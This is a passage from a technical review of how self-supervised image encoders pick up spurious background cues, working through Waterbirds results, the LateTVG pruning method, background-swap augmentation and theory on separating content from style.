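The four-image example carries over with the background in place of the domain. The links stay the same: $r=0.50$ for views that share both class and cue, $s=0.25$ for the cue only, $c=0.15$ for the class only and $g=0.10$ for neither. The background coordinate again has strength 0.50 and the class coordinate 0.30, so a three-dimensional encoder gives

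$$\begin{aligned}
f(\text{waterbird on water})&=(1,\;\;\;0.71,\;\;\;0.55)\\
f(\text{landbird on land})&=(1,\,-0.71,\,-0.55)\\
f(\text{waterbird on land})&=(1,\,-0.71,\;\;\;0.55)\\
f(\text{landbird on water})&=(1,\;\;\;0.71,\,-0.55).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the head's labelled data contain only the first two images, so that the label always agrees with the cue. Both the second and the third coordinate separate these images. The head with the smallest weights uses each coordinate in proportion to its size:

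$$w=\frac{(0,\;0.71,\;0.55)}{0.50+0.30}.$$

It scores the waterbird on water at 1 and the landbird on land at −1. The waterbird on land gets $(-0.50+0.30)/0.80=-0.25$, so the head calls it a landbird. In terms of the links, its score is

$$\frac{(r+c-s-g)-(r+s-c-g)}{(r+c-s-g)+(r+s-c-g)}=\frac{c-s}{r-g}.$$

The denominator is positive as long as two views share both class and cue more often than they share neither. The head therefore misclassifies the conflicting images exactly when the cue link exceeds the class link. Swapping the two links would change the score to 0.25, which gives the correct class. Adding a fourth dimension for the product of the two signs would make no difference, because the product is the same for both training images.

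This condition is stricter than the one for sketches and photographs, where the labelled images all came from one domain and the class link only had to exceed $g$.

Which link is larger depends on what augmentation does to a single image. With $r'$, $c'$, $s'$ and $g'$ again the probabilities that it changes nothing, only the cue, only the class, or both,

$$s-c=2(r'-g')(s'-c').$$

If augmentation changes nothing more often than it changes both, the cue link is larger exactly when augmentation is more likely to change only the apparent class than only the cue. That seems plausible for birds. A crop can easily cut off the beak and feet, but almost any piece of a lake still looks like water. (Readers who check the original proof should know that Hamidieh and colleagues use the symbol $\alpha$ for the cue link in their definitions and for the class link in the derivation.)

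They estimated the links much as Shen and colleagues did, from the errors of linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings. The average errors, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Cue link | Class link | Sharing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |

The cue link is larger on all four datasets, although the CLIP-based estimates for DomainNet had the opposite order. But augmentation is not the only source of the errors, because the cue link also rises if CLIP embeddings separate waterbirds from landbirds poorly in unaltered photographs. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the links using SimSiam's usual augmentations without blur, but trained their encoders without colour distortion, so the links during training may have differed.

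### Why a balanced head did not solve the problem

If the head is fitted on all four images, the background no longer predicts the label, so the head puts all its weight on the class coordinate and classifies every image correctly. The calculation therefore cannot explain a failure that remains with balanced data.

Hamidieh and colleagues did balance the head's data, by discarding images from the larger groups until all groups were the same size. They also trained encoders from scratch with labels for comparison. Accuracy in per cent was:

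| Dataset | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | SimCLR, worst group | Supervised, average | Supervised, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.7 | 48.3 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 41.1 |
| MetaShift | 55.8 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 89.8 | 83.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.1 | 43.4 | 36.5 | 89.9 | 79.6 |
| CelebA | 81.9 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 91.9 | 81.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 82.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 | 94.9 |

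On Waterbirds, the head on SimSiam's embeddings performs near chance, with 50.7% accuracy on average and 48.3% on the worst group. A head that followed the background would get most of the birds on matching backgrounds right and most of those on conflicting backgrounds wrong, so this head does not seem to make much use of the background or any other feature.

One explanation is feature suppression, with the background as the easier feature. Measurements on SimSiam's embeddings fit this. A classifier distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds on the same background misclassified 44.9% of augmented images, while one distinguishing land from water behind the same type of bird misclassified only 9.4%.

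But Waterbirds may also be too small. It has 4,795 training images, and even with labels, training from scratch gave an average accuracy of only 67.9%. When Hamidieh and colleagues used encoders pre-trained on ImageNet instead, worst-group accuracy rose to 79.3% for SimSiam and 78.8% for SimCLR. Training SimSiam on the same birds with the backgrounds blanked out would help separate the two explanations, but their comparison did not include this control.

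The missing colour distortion probably made matters worse, since the colours of lakes and forests are an obvious shortcut for matching crops.

The head might also be part of the problem. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land, so a balanced set has at most 224 images, which is few for fitting a classifier with hundreds of inputs. On CelebA, penalising the size of the head's weights raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5%. On Waterbirds, however, the penalty made almost no difference, and the ImageNet encoders did well with the same kind of head, so the main problem there must be in the embeddings.

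The result on Spurious CIFAR-10 looks more like genuine reliance on a cue. Average accuracy is 75.1%, so the encoder learned a good deal about the classes, but accuracy on the worst group is more than 30 points lower. Some of this gap arises because the dataset has more groups, and the worst of many groups tends to score lower than the worst of four.

### Balancing the groups during pre-training

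If group labels are available, one can also balance the data on which the encoder trains. Hamidieh and colleagues tried three ways: matching the proportions of the validation set, discarding images from large groups, and repeating images from small groups. The changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Matching validation set | Discarding images | Repeating images |
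|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +3.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| CelebA | −1.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| MetaShift | −3.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Colored MNIST | −8.7 | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | −8.3 | −14.4 | −19.4 |

None of the three helped consistently. Some of the differences are also smaller than the reported uncertainty of the original results, which is ±1.8 points on Waterbirds and ±8.9 on Spurious CIFAR-10.

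Balancing the groups does not address the links, because $s-c$ depends only on the probabilities that augmentation changes the class or the cue of a single image. If augmentation treats all groups alike, the number of images in each group does not affect $s-c$. The groups in the four-image example are already balanced, yet recording the background still lowers the loss more than recording the bird does. In supervised training, by contrast, balancing removes the reward for using the background, because the background no longer predicts the label.

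Balancing also has drawbacks, since discarding images leaves less to learn from and repeating them adds no variety. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 images for pre-training, yet worst-group accuracy was 48.8%, about the same as with the full set. This again suggests SimSiam learned almost nothing about the birds in either case.

### Making the second view with a pruned network

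Hamidieh and colleagues propose a method called LateTVG, which changes the encoder instead of the images. It makes two augmented views as usual, then passes one through the encoder and the other through a pruned copy, in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero. Training pulls the two embeddings together. LateTVG updates the pruned copy during training and discards it at the end.

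They reason that late layers hold high-level features, including the cue, and that pruning is known to harm supervised networks most on rare kinds of examples. If the same holds here, the paired embeddings of a rare image differ more, so that image counts for more in the loss. They present this as a hypothesis.

The method needs no group labels for training, though choosing the best pruning setting by worst-group accuracy does. Worst-group accuracy with SimSiam, in per cent, was:

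| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, average of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 |

The averages are safer to rely on. For three datasets, the worst-group accuracy reported for the best setting is higher than the average accuracy beside it (79.6% against 70.1% on MetaShift). That is impossible for one classifier on one test set, so the two figures must come from different runs or contain an error. Going by the averages, LateTVG clearly helped on MetaShift and Spurious CIFAR-10, helped somewhat on CelebA and Waterbirds, and did not help on Colored MNIST.

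On Waterbirds, LateTVG seems mainly to have made the background harder to identify. The error in telling land from water rose from 9.4% to 13.5%, while the error in telling the birds apart barely fell, from 44.9% to 44.6%.

A test on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, is less favourable to LateTVG than Hamidieh and colleagues suggest. They greyed out the object in each image and took lower accuracy as a sign that the model relied less on the surroundings. LateTVG did lower accuracy on the greyed-out images, but it also lowered accuracy on intact ones. The gap between the two barely changed, at 17.9 points for SimSiam and between 17.6 and 18.5 for the four LateTVG settings.

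### Sampling the images that the encoder learns slowly

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, resample images without using group labels. They noticed that during SimCLR training, the two views of an image become similar sooner if the image's spurious cue agrees with its class, so slow progress can be used as a proxy for membership of a rare group.

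For each image $i$ they keep a running average $s_i$ of the similarity between its views, and sample the image with a probability proportional to

$$h(s_i)=\max\big(0,\;s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\big),$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the similarities. They set $\gamma$ to 10, so an image whose similarity is 10% above the threshold gets a weight of zero until the next update.

They left out Waterbirds because they considered it too small. Their main test was Corrupted CIFAR-10, which gives most training images of a class the same type of damage, such as blur for frogs, and damages the test images at random. They fitted the linear head on the same biased data as the encoder. When 95% of the training images followed the pattern, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.0%, compared with 45.4% for the implicit feature modification of Robinson and colleagues. When 99.5% did, accuracy rose from 23.0%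 to 24.2%. On CelebA, the proportion of blond men classified as blond rose from 37.2% to 38.9%.

These gains are small, and the choice of training method mattered more. In the 95% case without resampling, SimSiam reached 21.2%, while DINO, which trains an encoder to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, reached 52.8%. Most of Hamidieh and colleagues' results come from SimSiam, so they may not be typical of self-supervised training in general.

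Because the head's data were biased, the gains could come from the encoder recording more about the object or from a change in the relative scale of the features. Zhu and colleagues found that their method spread the variance of the embeddings more evenly across directions. In the four-image example, giving the background and class coordinates equal size would raise the score of the waterbird on land from −0.25 to 0, which is on the boundary. A few conflicting images in the head's data could then move the score to the correct side.

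*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) directly tests rescaling on frozen embeddings. Whitening gives every direction in the embeddings the same variance. It also improved robustness with a DINO encoder on Waterbirds. On CelebA, whitening that encoder's embeddings worked about as well as rescaling each coordinate separately. Since the encoder is frozen, any gain must come from how the head uses what the embeddings already contain.

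*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that selecting or reweighting examples cannot guarantee reliable features, because spurious correlations are only partly observable. Learning speed has this weakness, since an image may be slow to learn because its cue conflicts with its class or because it is blurred or unusual.

### Where unsupervised training does better than labels

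Shi, Torr and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022). They compared SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL with four kinds of autoencoder and with supervised training. They trained each encoder on the original data and fitted the head on a small amount of data from the test distribution.

In MNIST-CIFAR, each training image joins a handwritten 0 to a car or a 1 to a plane, and the test pairs them at random. In CdSprites, the colour of a simple figure gives away its shape. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from several continents. Shi and colleagues also made versions of these two in which the hospital or region determined the label in the training data. Accuracy in per cent was:

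| Test | Self-supervised (average of three) | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, car or plane | 86.1 | 79.9 | 51.5 |
| CdSprites, shape | 82.7 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 89.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Camelyon17, hospital tied to label | 80.9 | 83.1 | 73.4 |
| FMoW, worst group | 29.6 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
| FMoW, region tied to label, worst group | 26.9 | 18.3 | 25.7 |

On MNIST-CIFAR, the result depended on which data the head was fitted on. When Shi and colleagues fitted it on the original, correlated data instead, all three kinds of encoder got about 51% on cars and planes, close to guessing. The self-supervised encoders' representations contained information about the vehicles, but a head fitted on the correlated data relied on the digits. The supervised encoder's representations did not contain that information in a form that any linear head could use.

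Shi and colleagues suggest that Robinson and colleagues reached opposite conclusions because they ignored this bias in the head. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because colour, shape and texture were independent in Trifeature. No correlation between them could have biased the head towards colour, yet some encoders still represented shape poorly.

The strength of the correlation partly explains why Shi's results differ from those of Hamidieh and colleagues. In Shi's experiments, self-supervised training had its clearest advantage when the cue predicted the training label perfectly. The cue alone is then enough to fit the labels, whereas matching views still rewards an encoder for recording whatever distinguishes one image from another. When the correlation in CdSprites was weaker, supervised training did equally well. The Waterbirds training set includes some images whose background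 conflicts with the label, and supervised training can use those labels to learn from them.

The amount of information in the cue may also matter. A digit that is either 0 or 1 carries only one bit, whereas a photographic background can be almost enough to identify an image.

Labels can also help when images are corrupted. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compared SimCLR with supervised training on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, using the same augmentations for both. As fog or frost became more severe, supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable, while self-supervised accuracy could fall from about 80% to 40%. The paper attributes the drop to augmentations that do not match the noise, a mismatch that labels compensate for in supervised training.

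### Large pre-trained encoders

Few practitioners would train an encoder on 4,795 bird pictures today. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, tested frozen DINOv2 encoders, successors of DINO trained on about 142 million images. Their results extend those of Hamidieh and colleagues. All the figures in the following table are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent, with a head fitted on balanced groups:

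| Encoder | Pre-training data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | Waterbirds | 48.3 |
| SimSiam | ImageNet | 79.3 |
| Supervised | ImageNet | 84.3 |
| DINOv2, 21 million weights | 142 million images | 90.4 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion weights | 142 million images | 96.4 |

The architecture and training method change along with the data, so the table does not isolate the effect of scale. It does show that pairing views of the same image can produce embeddings that let a linear head classify the bird reliably. DINOv2 has no individual negatives either, so this is not direct evidence about InfoNCE.

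The small DINOv2 encoder reached 72.7% with a head fitted on the unbalanced data, and the large one reached 92.8%. Balancing the data added 17.7 points for the small encoder and 3.6 for the large one. The small encoder's embeddings contained information about the bird, but a head fitted on unbalanced data relied too much on the background.

Such encoders now score close to the ceiling on Waterbirds, but not on harder benchmarks. On the most difficult version of Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures with correlated backgrounds, the large encoder reached 52.4% with an ordinary head and 73.9% with a balanced head. On cats and dogs from MetaShift, balancing lowered its worst-group accuracy slightly, from 76.8% to 74.2%.

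*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model outperforms its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. These tests use unusual renderings, sketches, and objects in unfamiliar positions. They don't divide the images by a known cue, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from relying less on backgrounds.

Rammohan and colleagues also measured how much of each encoder's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of the image, fell inside a box around the bird. The share was 76.7% for the smallest DINOv3 model and 57.7% for the largest. It also fell with size in DINOv2, although the larger DINOv2 encoders had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They then cropped images around the points where a small DINOv2 encoder's attention was strongest, computed embeddings from the crops and fitted an ordinary head. Cropping raised the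 small encoder's worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 80.4% on Waterbirds and from 25.0% to 58.1% on the difficult version of Spawrious, without any group labels.

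## Views designed to change the background, and views that erase the signal

Two views of a waterbird can still show the same lake even if the encoder is pruned or the images are resampled. A more direct remedy is to cut out the bird and put it on a different background, so that the background no longer identifies the matching view. This requires a program that can separate the object from its surroundings, and it assumes that later tasks need only the object.

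### Replacing backgrounds during pre-training

In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) applied this idea to ImageNet with BYOL, SwAV and MoCo-v2, a version of momentum contrast. To find the foregrounds without human annotation, they trained a saliency detector, a network that marks the pixels of the most prominent objects. They pre-trained it with BYOL, then trained it on 2,500 images to predict the noisy output of handcrafted detection methods. A detector trained on human-drawn masks led to nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so the cut-outs don't have to be exact.

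They tried three augmentations:

- **Grey background.** A uniform grey of random brightness replaces the background.
- **Random background.** The new background comes from another image in the batch, with the hole left by that image's own object filled in from its surroundings.
- **Background swap.** The anchor and the positive get different random backgrounds, and one extra negative gets the anchor's background.

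If $x$ is the anchor image, $m$ its mask (1 on the object and 0 elsewhere) and $x'$ a random other image, the extra negative is

$$x^-=m\,x'+(1-m)\,x .$$

An encoder that relies on the background will place this negative close to the anchor, so the push term will act strongly on it. This applies the idea behind Proposition 2 of Robinson and colleagues to a single negative. BYOL and SwAV have no individual negatives, so they can use only the grey and random backgrounds.

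The augmentations changed only a minority of views. In one comparison with MoCo-v2, 10% of anchors and 10% of positives got a random background, and 20% of anchors got a matched negative. ImageNet accuracy with a linear head rose from 67.7% to 68.3% with random backgrounds in the anchors only, to 69.1% with random backgrounds in both anchors and positives, and to 69.7% when matched negatives were added.

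Using grey backgrounds in the anchors alone had almost no effect (67.8%), but using them in both views gave 69.3%. MoCo-v2 stores positives and later reuses them as negatives, so anchors with grey backgrounds are compared with negatives that also have them. Ryali and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of grey backgrounds comes from these accidental matches between anchors and negatives.

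The four-image example suggests why changing a minority of backgrounds can be enough. In that example, the background coordinate had strength 0.50 and the class coordinate 0.30. If a fraction $q$ of views gets a random background, the background signs of two views agree more often than chance only when both keep the original, so the background strength falls to $0.50\,(1-q)^2$. It is 0.41 at $q=0.1$, drops below the class's 0.30 at about $q=0.23$, and is 0.25 at $q=0.3$. Once the background is weaker than the class, even a head fitted only on birds that match their backgrounds would classify a waterbird on land correctly.

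### Gains on changed backgrounds

ImageNet-9 is a test with nine broad classes in which objects appear on backgrounds taken from other photographs. In its hardest version, every background comes from the next class in a fixed order, so it is systematically misleading. After 220 passes of MoCo-v2 pre-training, accuracy in per cent was:

| Test images | Supervised | MoCo-v2 | With grey backgrounds | With background swaps |
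|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Object on black | 86.8 | 74.4 | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| Background from the same class | 86.2 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| Background from a random image | 78.9 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| Background from the next class | 77.2 | 67.0 | 73.0 | 82.2 |

The gap in accuracy between images with same-class backgrounds and images with random backgrounds measures how much a model relies on the background. Swapping backgrounds during training reduced this gap from 11.1 points to 3.8. Without background augmentation, BYOL's gap grew with longer training, from 6.6 points after 300 passes through the data to 9.1 after 1,000.

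Both the training images and these test images contain objects pasted onto other backgrounds, so some of the gain may come from training on pasted images. The swaps helped less on tests without pasted objects. After 800 passes, they raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 58.9% to 60.3% on ImageNet-v2, a newer test set for the same classes, and from 17.4% to 20.8% on ObjectNet, which varies background, viewpoint and orientation. They also raised it from 30.4% to 33.5% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions, and from 4.2% to 5.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that many classifiers get wrong.

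The same augmentations brought no clear benefit to supervised training (76.6% at best, against 76.4% without them) or to RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Ryali and colleagues speculate that changing backgrounds helps when training compares images for similarity, because the network can then use the background as a shortcut for matching them. This comparison used ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so supervised networks may still have become more robust to unusual backgrounds.

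Changing the background lowers accuracy when the background is the core feature. On Places-205, where the task is to recognise the scene, background swaps reduced MoCo-v2's accuracy from 28.7% to 25.8%, and random backgrounds reduced BYOL's from 44.5% to 42.1%.

### Generated backgrounds and what they require

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) generates new backgrounds instead of reusing existing ones. One program finds the object named by the class label, a second traces its outline, and an image generator creates a new background from a text prompt. The method then pastes the original object back in and discards any result in which the first program no longer detects it. Each Waterbirds photograph yields four variants, with an ocean, a lake, mountains or a forest as the background.

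Two variants of the same bird then form a positive pair. Of the six possible pairs, two share the cue (ocean with lake, mountains with forest) and four do not. In the four-image calculation, this would give the background a strength of $1/3-2/3=-1/3$, so recording land or water would raise the loss.

The encoder starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and gets ten passes of this contrastive training. Yadav and colleagues then fine-tune it with labels using group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Besides Waterbirds, they tested cats and dogs from MetaShift and the foxes and wolves from NICO++, a general benchmark for image classification under changed conditions. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent with the standard deviation over three runs, was:

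| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| Refitting the last layer on balanced data | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Recombining parts of existing images | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| Generated variants | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

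On Waterbirds and NICO++, the lead over the best rival is only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The lead on MetaShift is larger, but that test set has only 460 images.

Removing the contrastive stage reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 89.6%. Group DRO achieved more than 89.6% without any generated images, so most of the contrastive stage's 2.9-point gain only makes up that difference. Removing the lower learning rates for the early layers reduced accuracy more, by 6.7 points.

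The method also requires detailed information about the cue. It uses class labels to find the object, group labels for training and validation, and prompts that describe the backgrounds. On Waterbirds, the prompts name both values of the cue. NICO++ is a fairer test in this respect, because the prompts describe grass, a road, rocks and water, while the test photographs show autumn scenes and dim light. The approach of Ryali and colleagues needs no group labels, but it also depends on the cue lying outside the object. Neither method could separate hair colour from gender in CelebA.

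### What the theory guarantees

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove that, under certain conditions, an encoder keeps exactly what augmentation leaves unchanged. They model an image and its augmented copy as

$$x=f(c,s),\qquad \tilde x=f(c,\tilde s).$$

Two augmented views of an image have the same content $c$ but differ in some or all of the style variables $s$. Whether a feature counts as content or style depends only on the augmentation. If the only augmentation is cropping, the grass behind a cow is content, but it becomes style once a program replaces backgrounds.

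Their main theorem concerns smooth encoders $g$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the embeddings spread. With unlimited negatives, the InfoNCE loss approximates this objective. The theorem states that $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the embedding contains all of the content and none of the style.

The proof first constructs an encoder that uses only the content and spreads it evenly over a cube. This encoder reaches the minimum because it always maps both views to the same point and its output has the highest possible entropy. Any other minimiser must also have both properties. It cannot depend on style, because the encodings of the two views would then differ with positive probability, and it cannot merge different contents, because its output would then not fill the cube evenly.

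The theorem assumes that different hidden factors always produce different images, that every combination of factors is possible, and that every style variable has some chance of changing. It also assumes that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the content. This last assumption explains why the theorem doesn't contradict Proposition 1 of Robinson and colleagues, in which an encoder minimises the loss while ignoring a feature. If the embedding has fewer dimensions than the content, an encoder can fill the whole cube using only part of the content.

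An embedding that leaves out the background can still predict it, because the background may depend on the content. In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the content almost perfectly from the embeddings. The embeddings explained 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, and 80% when the variables were correlated and style depended on content. Similarly, an embedding that records only the bird would correctly predict the background of 95% of Waterbirds training images.

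Von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of seven kinds of object under coloured lights. With small crops as the only augmentation, the embeddings predicted the background's hue perfectly, but a linear head classified the objects with 14% accuracy, no better than guessing. Adding colour distortion raised accuracy to 100%, so the crops still contained enough information to identify the class. The encoder trained on crops alone had therefore omitted information that survived augmentation, which is another case of feature suppression. The theorem rules out such an omission for a true minimiser of the right size.

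### Average pairs and worst pairs

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, ask how well an encoder will perform on data from a different distribution. Write $D_\pi$ for the distribution of augmented training images and $R(f;D_\pi)$ for the error of the best linear head on it. They prove a bound of the form

$$R(f;D_\pi)\le\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}^{1/4}+\tau\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two views, and $C$ is a constant. The term $\tau$ is small if augmentation can bring most members of a class close together, and $\gamma$ is large if the classes have well-separated average embeddings. The bound applies to the augmented images, so it is informative about a new domain only if that domain resembles them. For example, an encoder trained on grey digits with random colouring should do well on red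 digits.

But an encoder can still fail on rare inputs when the average distance between its representations of two views is small. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the input has two coordinates. The sign of the first determines the class, and augmentation multiplies the second by a random number. Suppose an encoder records the class only when the second coordinate is moderate, and outputs a constant when it is extreme. If extreme values are rare enough, the average distance can be as small as we like. In a domain where nearly all values are extreme, the same encoder outputs the constant for nearly every input, so it is useless for predicting the class.

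Zhao and colleagues replace the average distance with the largest one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\sup_{A,A'}\big\|f(A(x))-f(A'(x))\big\|^2,$$

where $A$ and $A'$ range over all the alterations. If this loss is small, a linear head with moderate weights has almost the same error under every alteration. In practice, they draw $m$ views of each image and use the two least similar ones as the positive pair.

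Training on the worst pair from several views, meaning the two whose representations are furthest apart, would give occasional background changes more influence. If 10% of views get a new background, the chance that at least one view has one is 19% with two views and 34% with four. When a changed view is present, the worst pair will tend to include it if the encoder still responds to backgrounds. But the worst pair may equally include a crop that missed the object, and pulling that crop towards a complete view teaches the encoder to ignore the object.

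### When augmentation removes a small sign

This risk is greatest when the class depends on a small detail, as it often does in medical scans. In *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, Wei and Yuan (2026) use the term "spurious invariance" for what happens when an encoder learns to ignore such details because augmentation obscured them. For instance, shifting the brightness of a CT scan could hide a faint lesion, and deforming the scan could distort the relevant anatomy.

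Their remedy is to represent each view as a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each dimension $j$ of the embedding. The main term of the loss pulls two views together by

$$\frac14\sum_j(\mu_{1j}-\mu_{2j})^2\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_{1j}^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_{2j}^2}\Big).$$

If the means differ by 1 in some dimension, that dimension adds 0.5 to the loss when both variances are 1, but only 0.125 when both are 4. The means can therefore differ on a feature without adding much to the loss if the encoder gives that feature a high variance. Other terms keep the two variances similar and stop them from growing without limit.

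Wei and Yuan pre-trained encoders on CT scans with three strengths of augmentation, then fine-tuned them to outline 13 abdominal organs. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and the true outlines, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Augmentation | Standard contrastive | With distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and masking | 81.07 | 83.02 |
| With brightness, contrast and noise | 80.75 | 83.20 |
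| With deformations as well | 80.65 | 83.27 |

Stronger augmentation lowered the standard method's score, as predicted, but only by 0.42 points on a validation set of six scans. Outlining organs is a weak test of the claim, since most organs are large and the claim is about subtle signs. Even with the mildest augmentation, the new method scored about two points higher than the standard method, so much of its advantage may have other causes.

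The method also cannot distinguish a lesion from a spurious cue. If an experimenter changes brightness to remove differences between scanners, high variance would also weaken the pressure to ignore those differences.

### Erasing a label some of the time

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that always preserving the label, as the medical example suggests augmentation should, is too strict a rule for an encoder that will serve several tasks. They used a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter images, within a limit on the total change, to make the views as hard as possible for the encoder to match.

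They added a shape, digits or letters to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained SimCLR with either the learned views or SimCLR's standard augmentations. A linear head for each task then gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Training images | Photograph, learned views | Photograph, standard views | Added item, learned views | Added item, standard views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | – |
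| With a shape | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| With letters | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

The viewmaker often drew over the digits and made them unreadable, but the encoder still represented both the digits and the photographs better than it did with standard views. With letters instead of digits, standard views did better on the photographs. The advantage of learned views was larger for spoken digits recorded over background noise. They gave 60.8% on the digits and 97.0% on the type of noise, while the best results from two standard sets of audio augmentations were 53.6% and 47.2%.

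Tamkin and colleagues prove a related result for a linear encoder. Adding noise to a feature the encoder has partly learned makes the next training step improve the other features more, as long as the encoder has not yet learned those features well and its weights are small. The theorem covers only a single step, but their simulations of whole training runs were consistent with it.

Linear heads still classify the digits with 94.3% accuracy, even though augmentation sometimes destroys them. Applied literally, the content-and-style theorem would treat such a digit as style, which the encoder should discard. The four-image arithmetic is a better guide here, because in it, erasing a feature in a fraction $q$ of views multiplies the feature's strength by $(1-q)^2$, which weakens the feature without removing it.

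These datasets are synthetic, and the added items are unrelated to the photographs. If the class were the easier feature to match, a viewmaker would presumably erase the class.

### Checking an augmentation before training

Whether an augmentation suits a task depends on how much it damages information about the spurious cue compared with information about the class. A practitioner can measure this before pre-training by fitting two classifiers on augmented views, one to predict the cue and one to predict the class.

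The labelled images should contain equal numbers from every group. Otherwise a classifier could infer the background from the bird, and the cue would seem to survive even if augmentation had removed it. All views of one photograph should go into either the training set or the test set. If the augmentation replaces backgrounds, each view should keep the cue label of the original photograph.

It is best to fit one pair of classifiers on unaltered images and another pair on augmented views. A classifier that has seen only clean images may fail on augmented ones simply because they look unfamiliar. For each label, the share of the signal that survives is

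$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{aug}}-a_0}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_0},$$

where $a_{\text{aug}}$ and $a_{\text{clean}}$ are the accuracies on augmented and clean images and $a_0$ is the accuracy of guessing. The two views of a pair must both keep a feature for it to help match them, so $\rho^2$ estimates how much of the feature's strength remains. With invented accuracies for a two-class bird task, the comparison might look like this:

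| Augmentation | Label | Clean | Augmented | $\rho$ | $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Background | 98% | 94% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Crops | Bird | 90% | 78% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Crops and new backgrounds | Background | 98% | 75% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Crops and new backgrounds | Bird | 90% | 76% | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Cropping alone damages the bird more than the background, which favours learning the background cue. Replacing the background as well damages the background more than the bird, although it also slightly damages the bird.

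The same average can result from a slight loss in every view or a total loss in a few. Tamkin and colleagues distinguished these cases by augmenting images 1,200 times and recording the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class. With the viewmaker, the probabilities formed two clusters, one for views that kept the added item and one for views that had lost it.

The class labels in this check must be as fine-grained as the later task requires. An organ classifier could score just as well on augmented scans even if augmentation had erased every small lesion. The check also needs cue labels, but only for a sample of the images, so it cannot detect a cue that nobody has thought to label.

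## Choosing positives by label and by inferred cue

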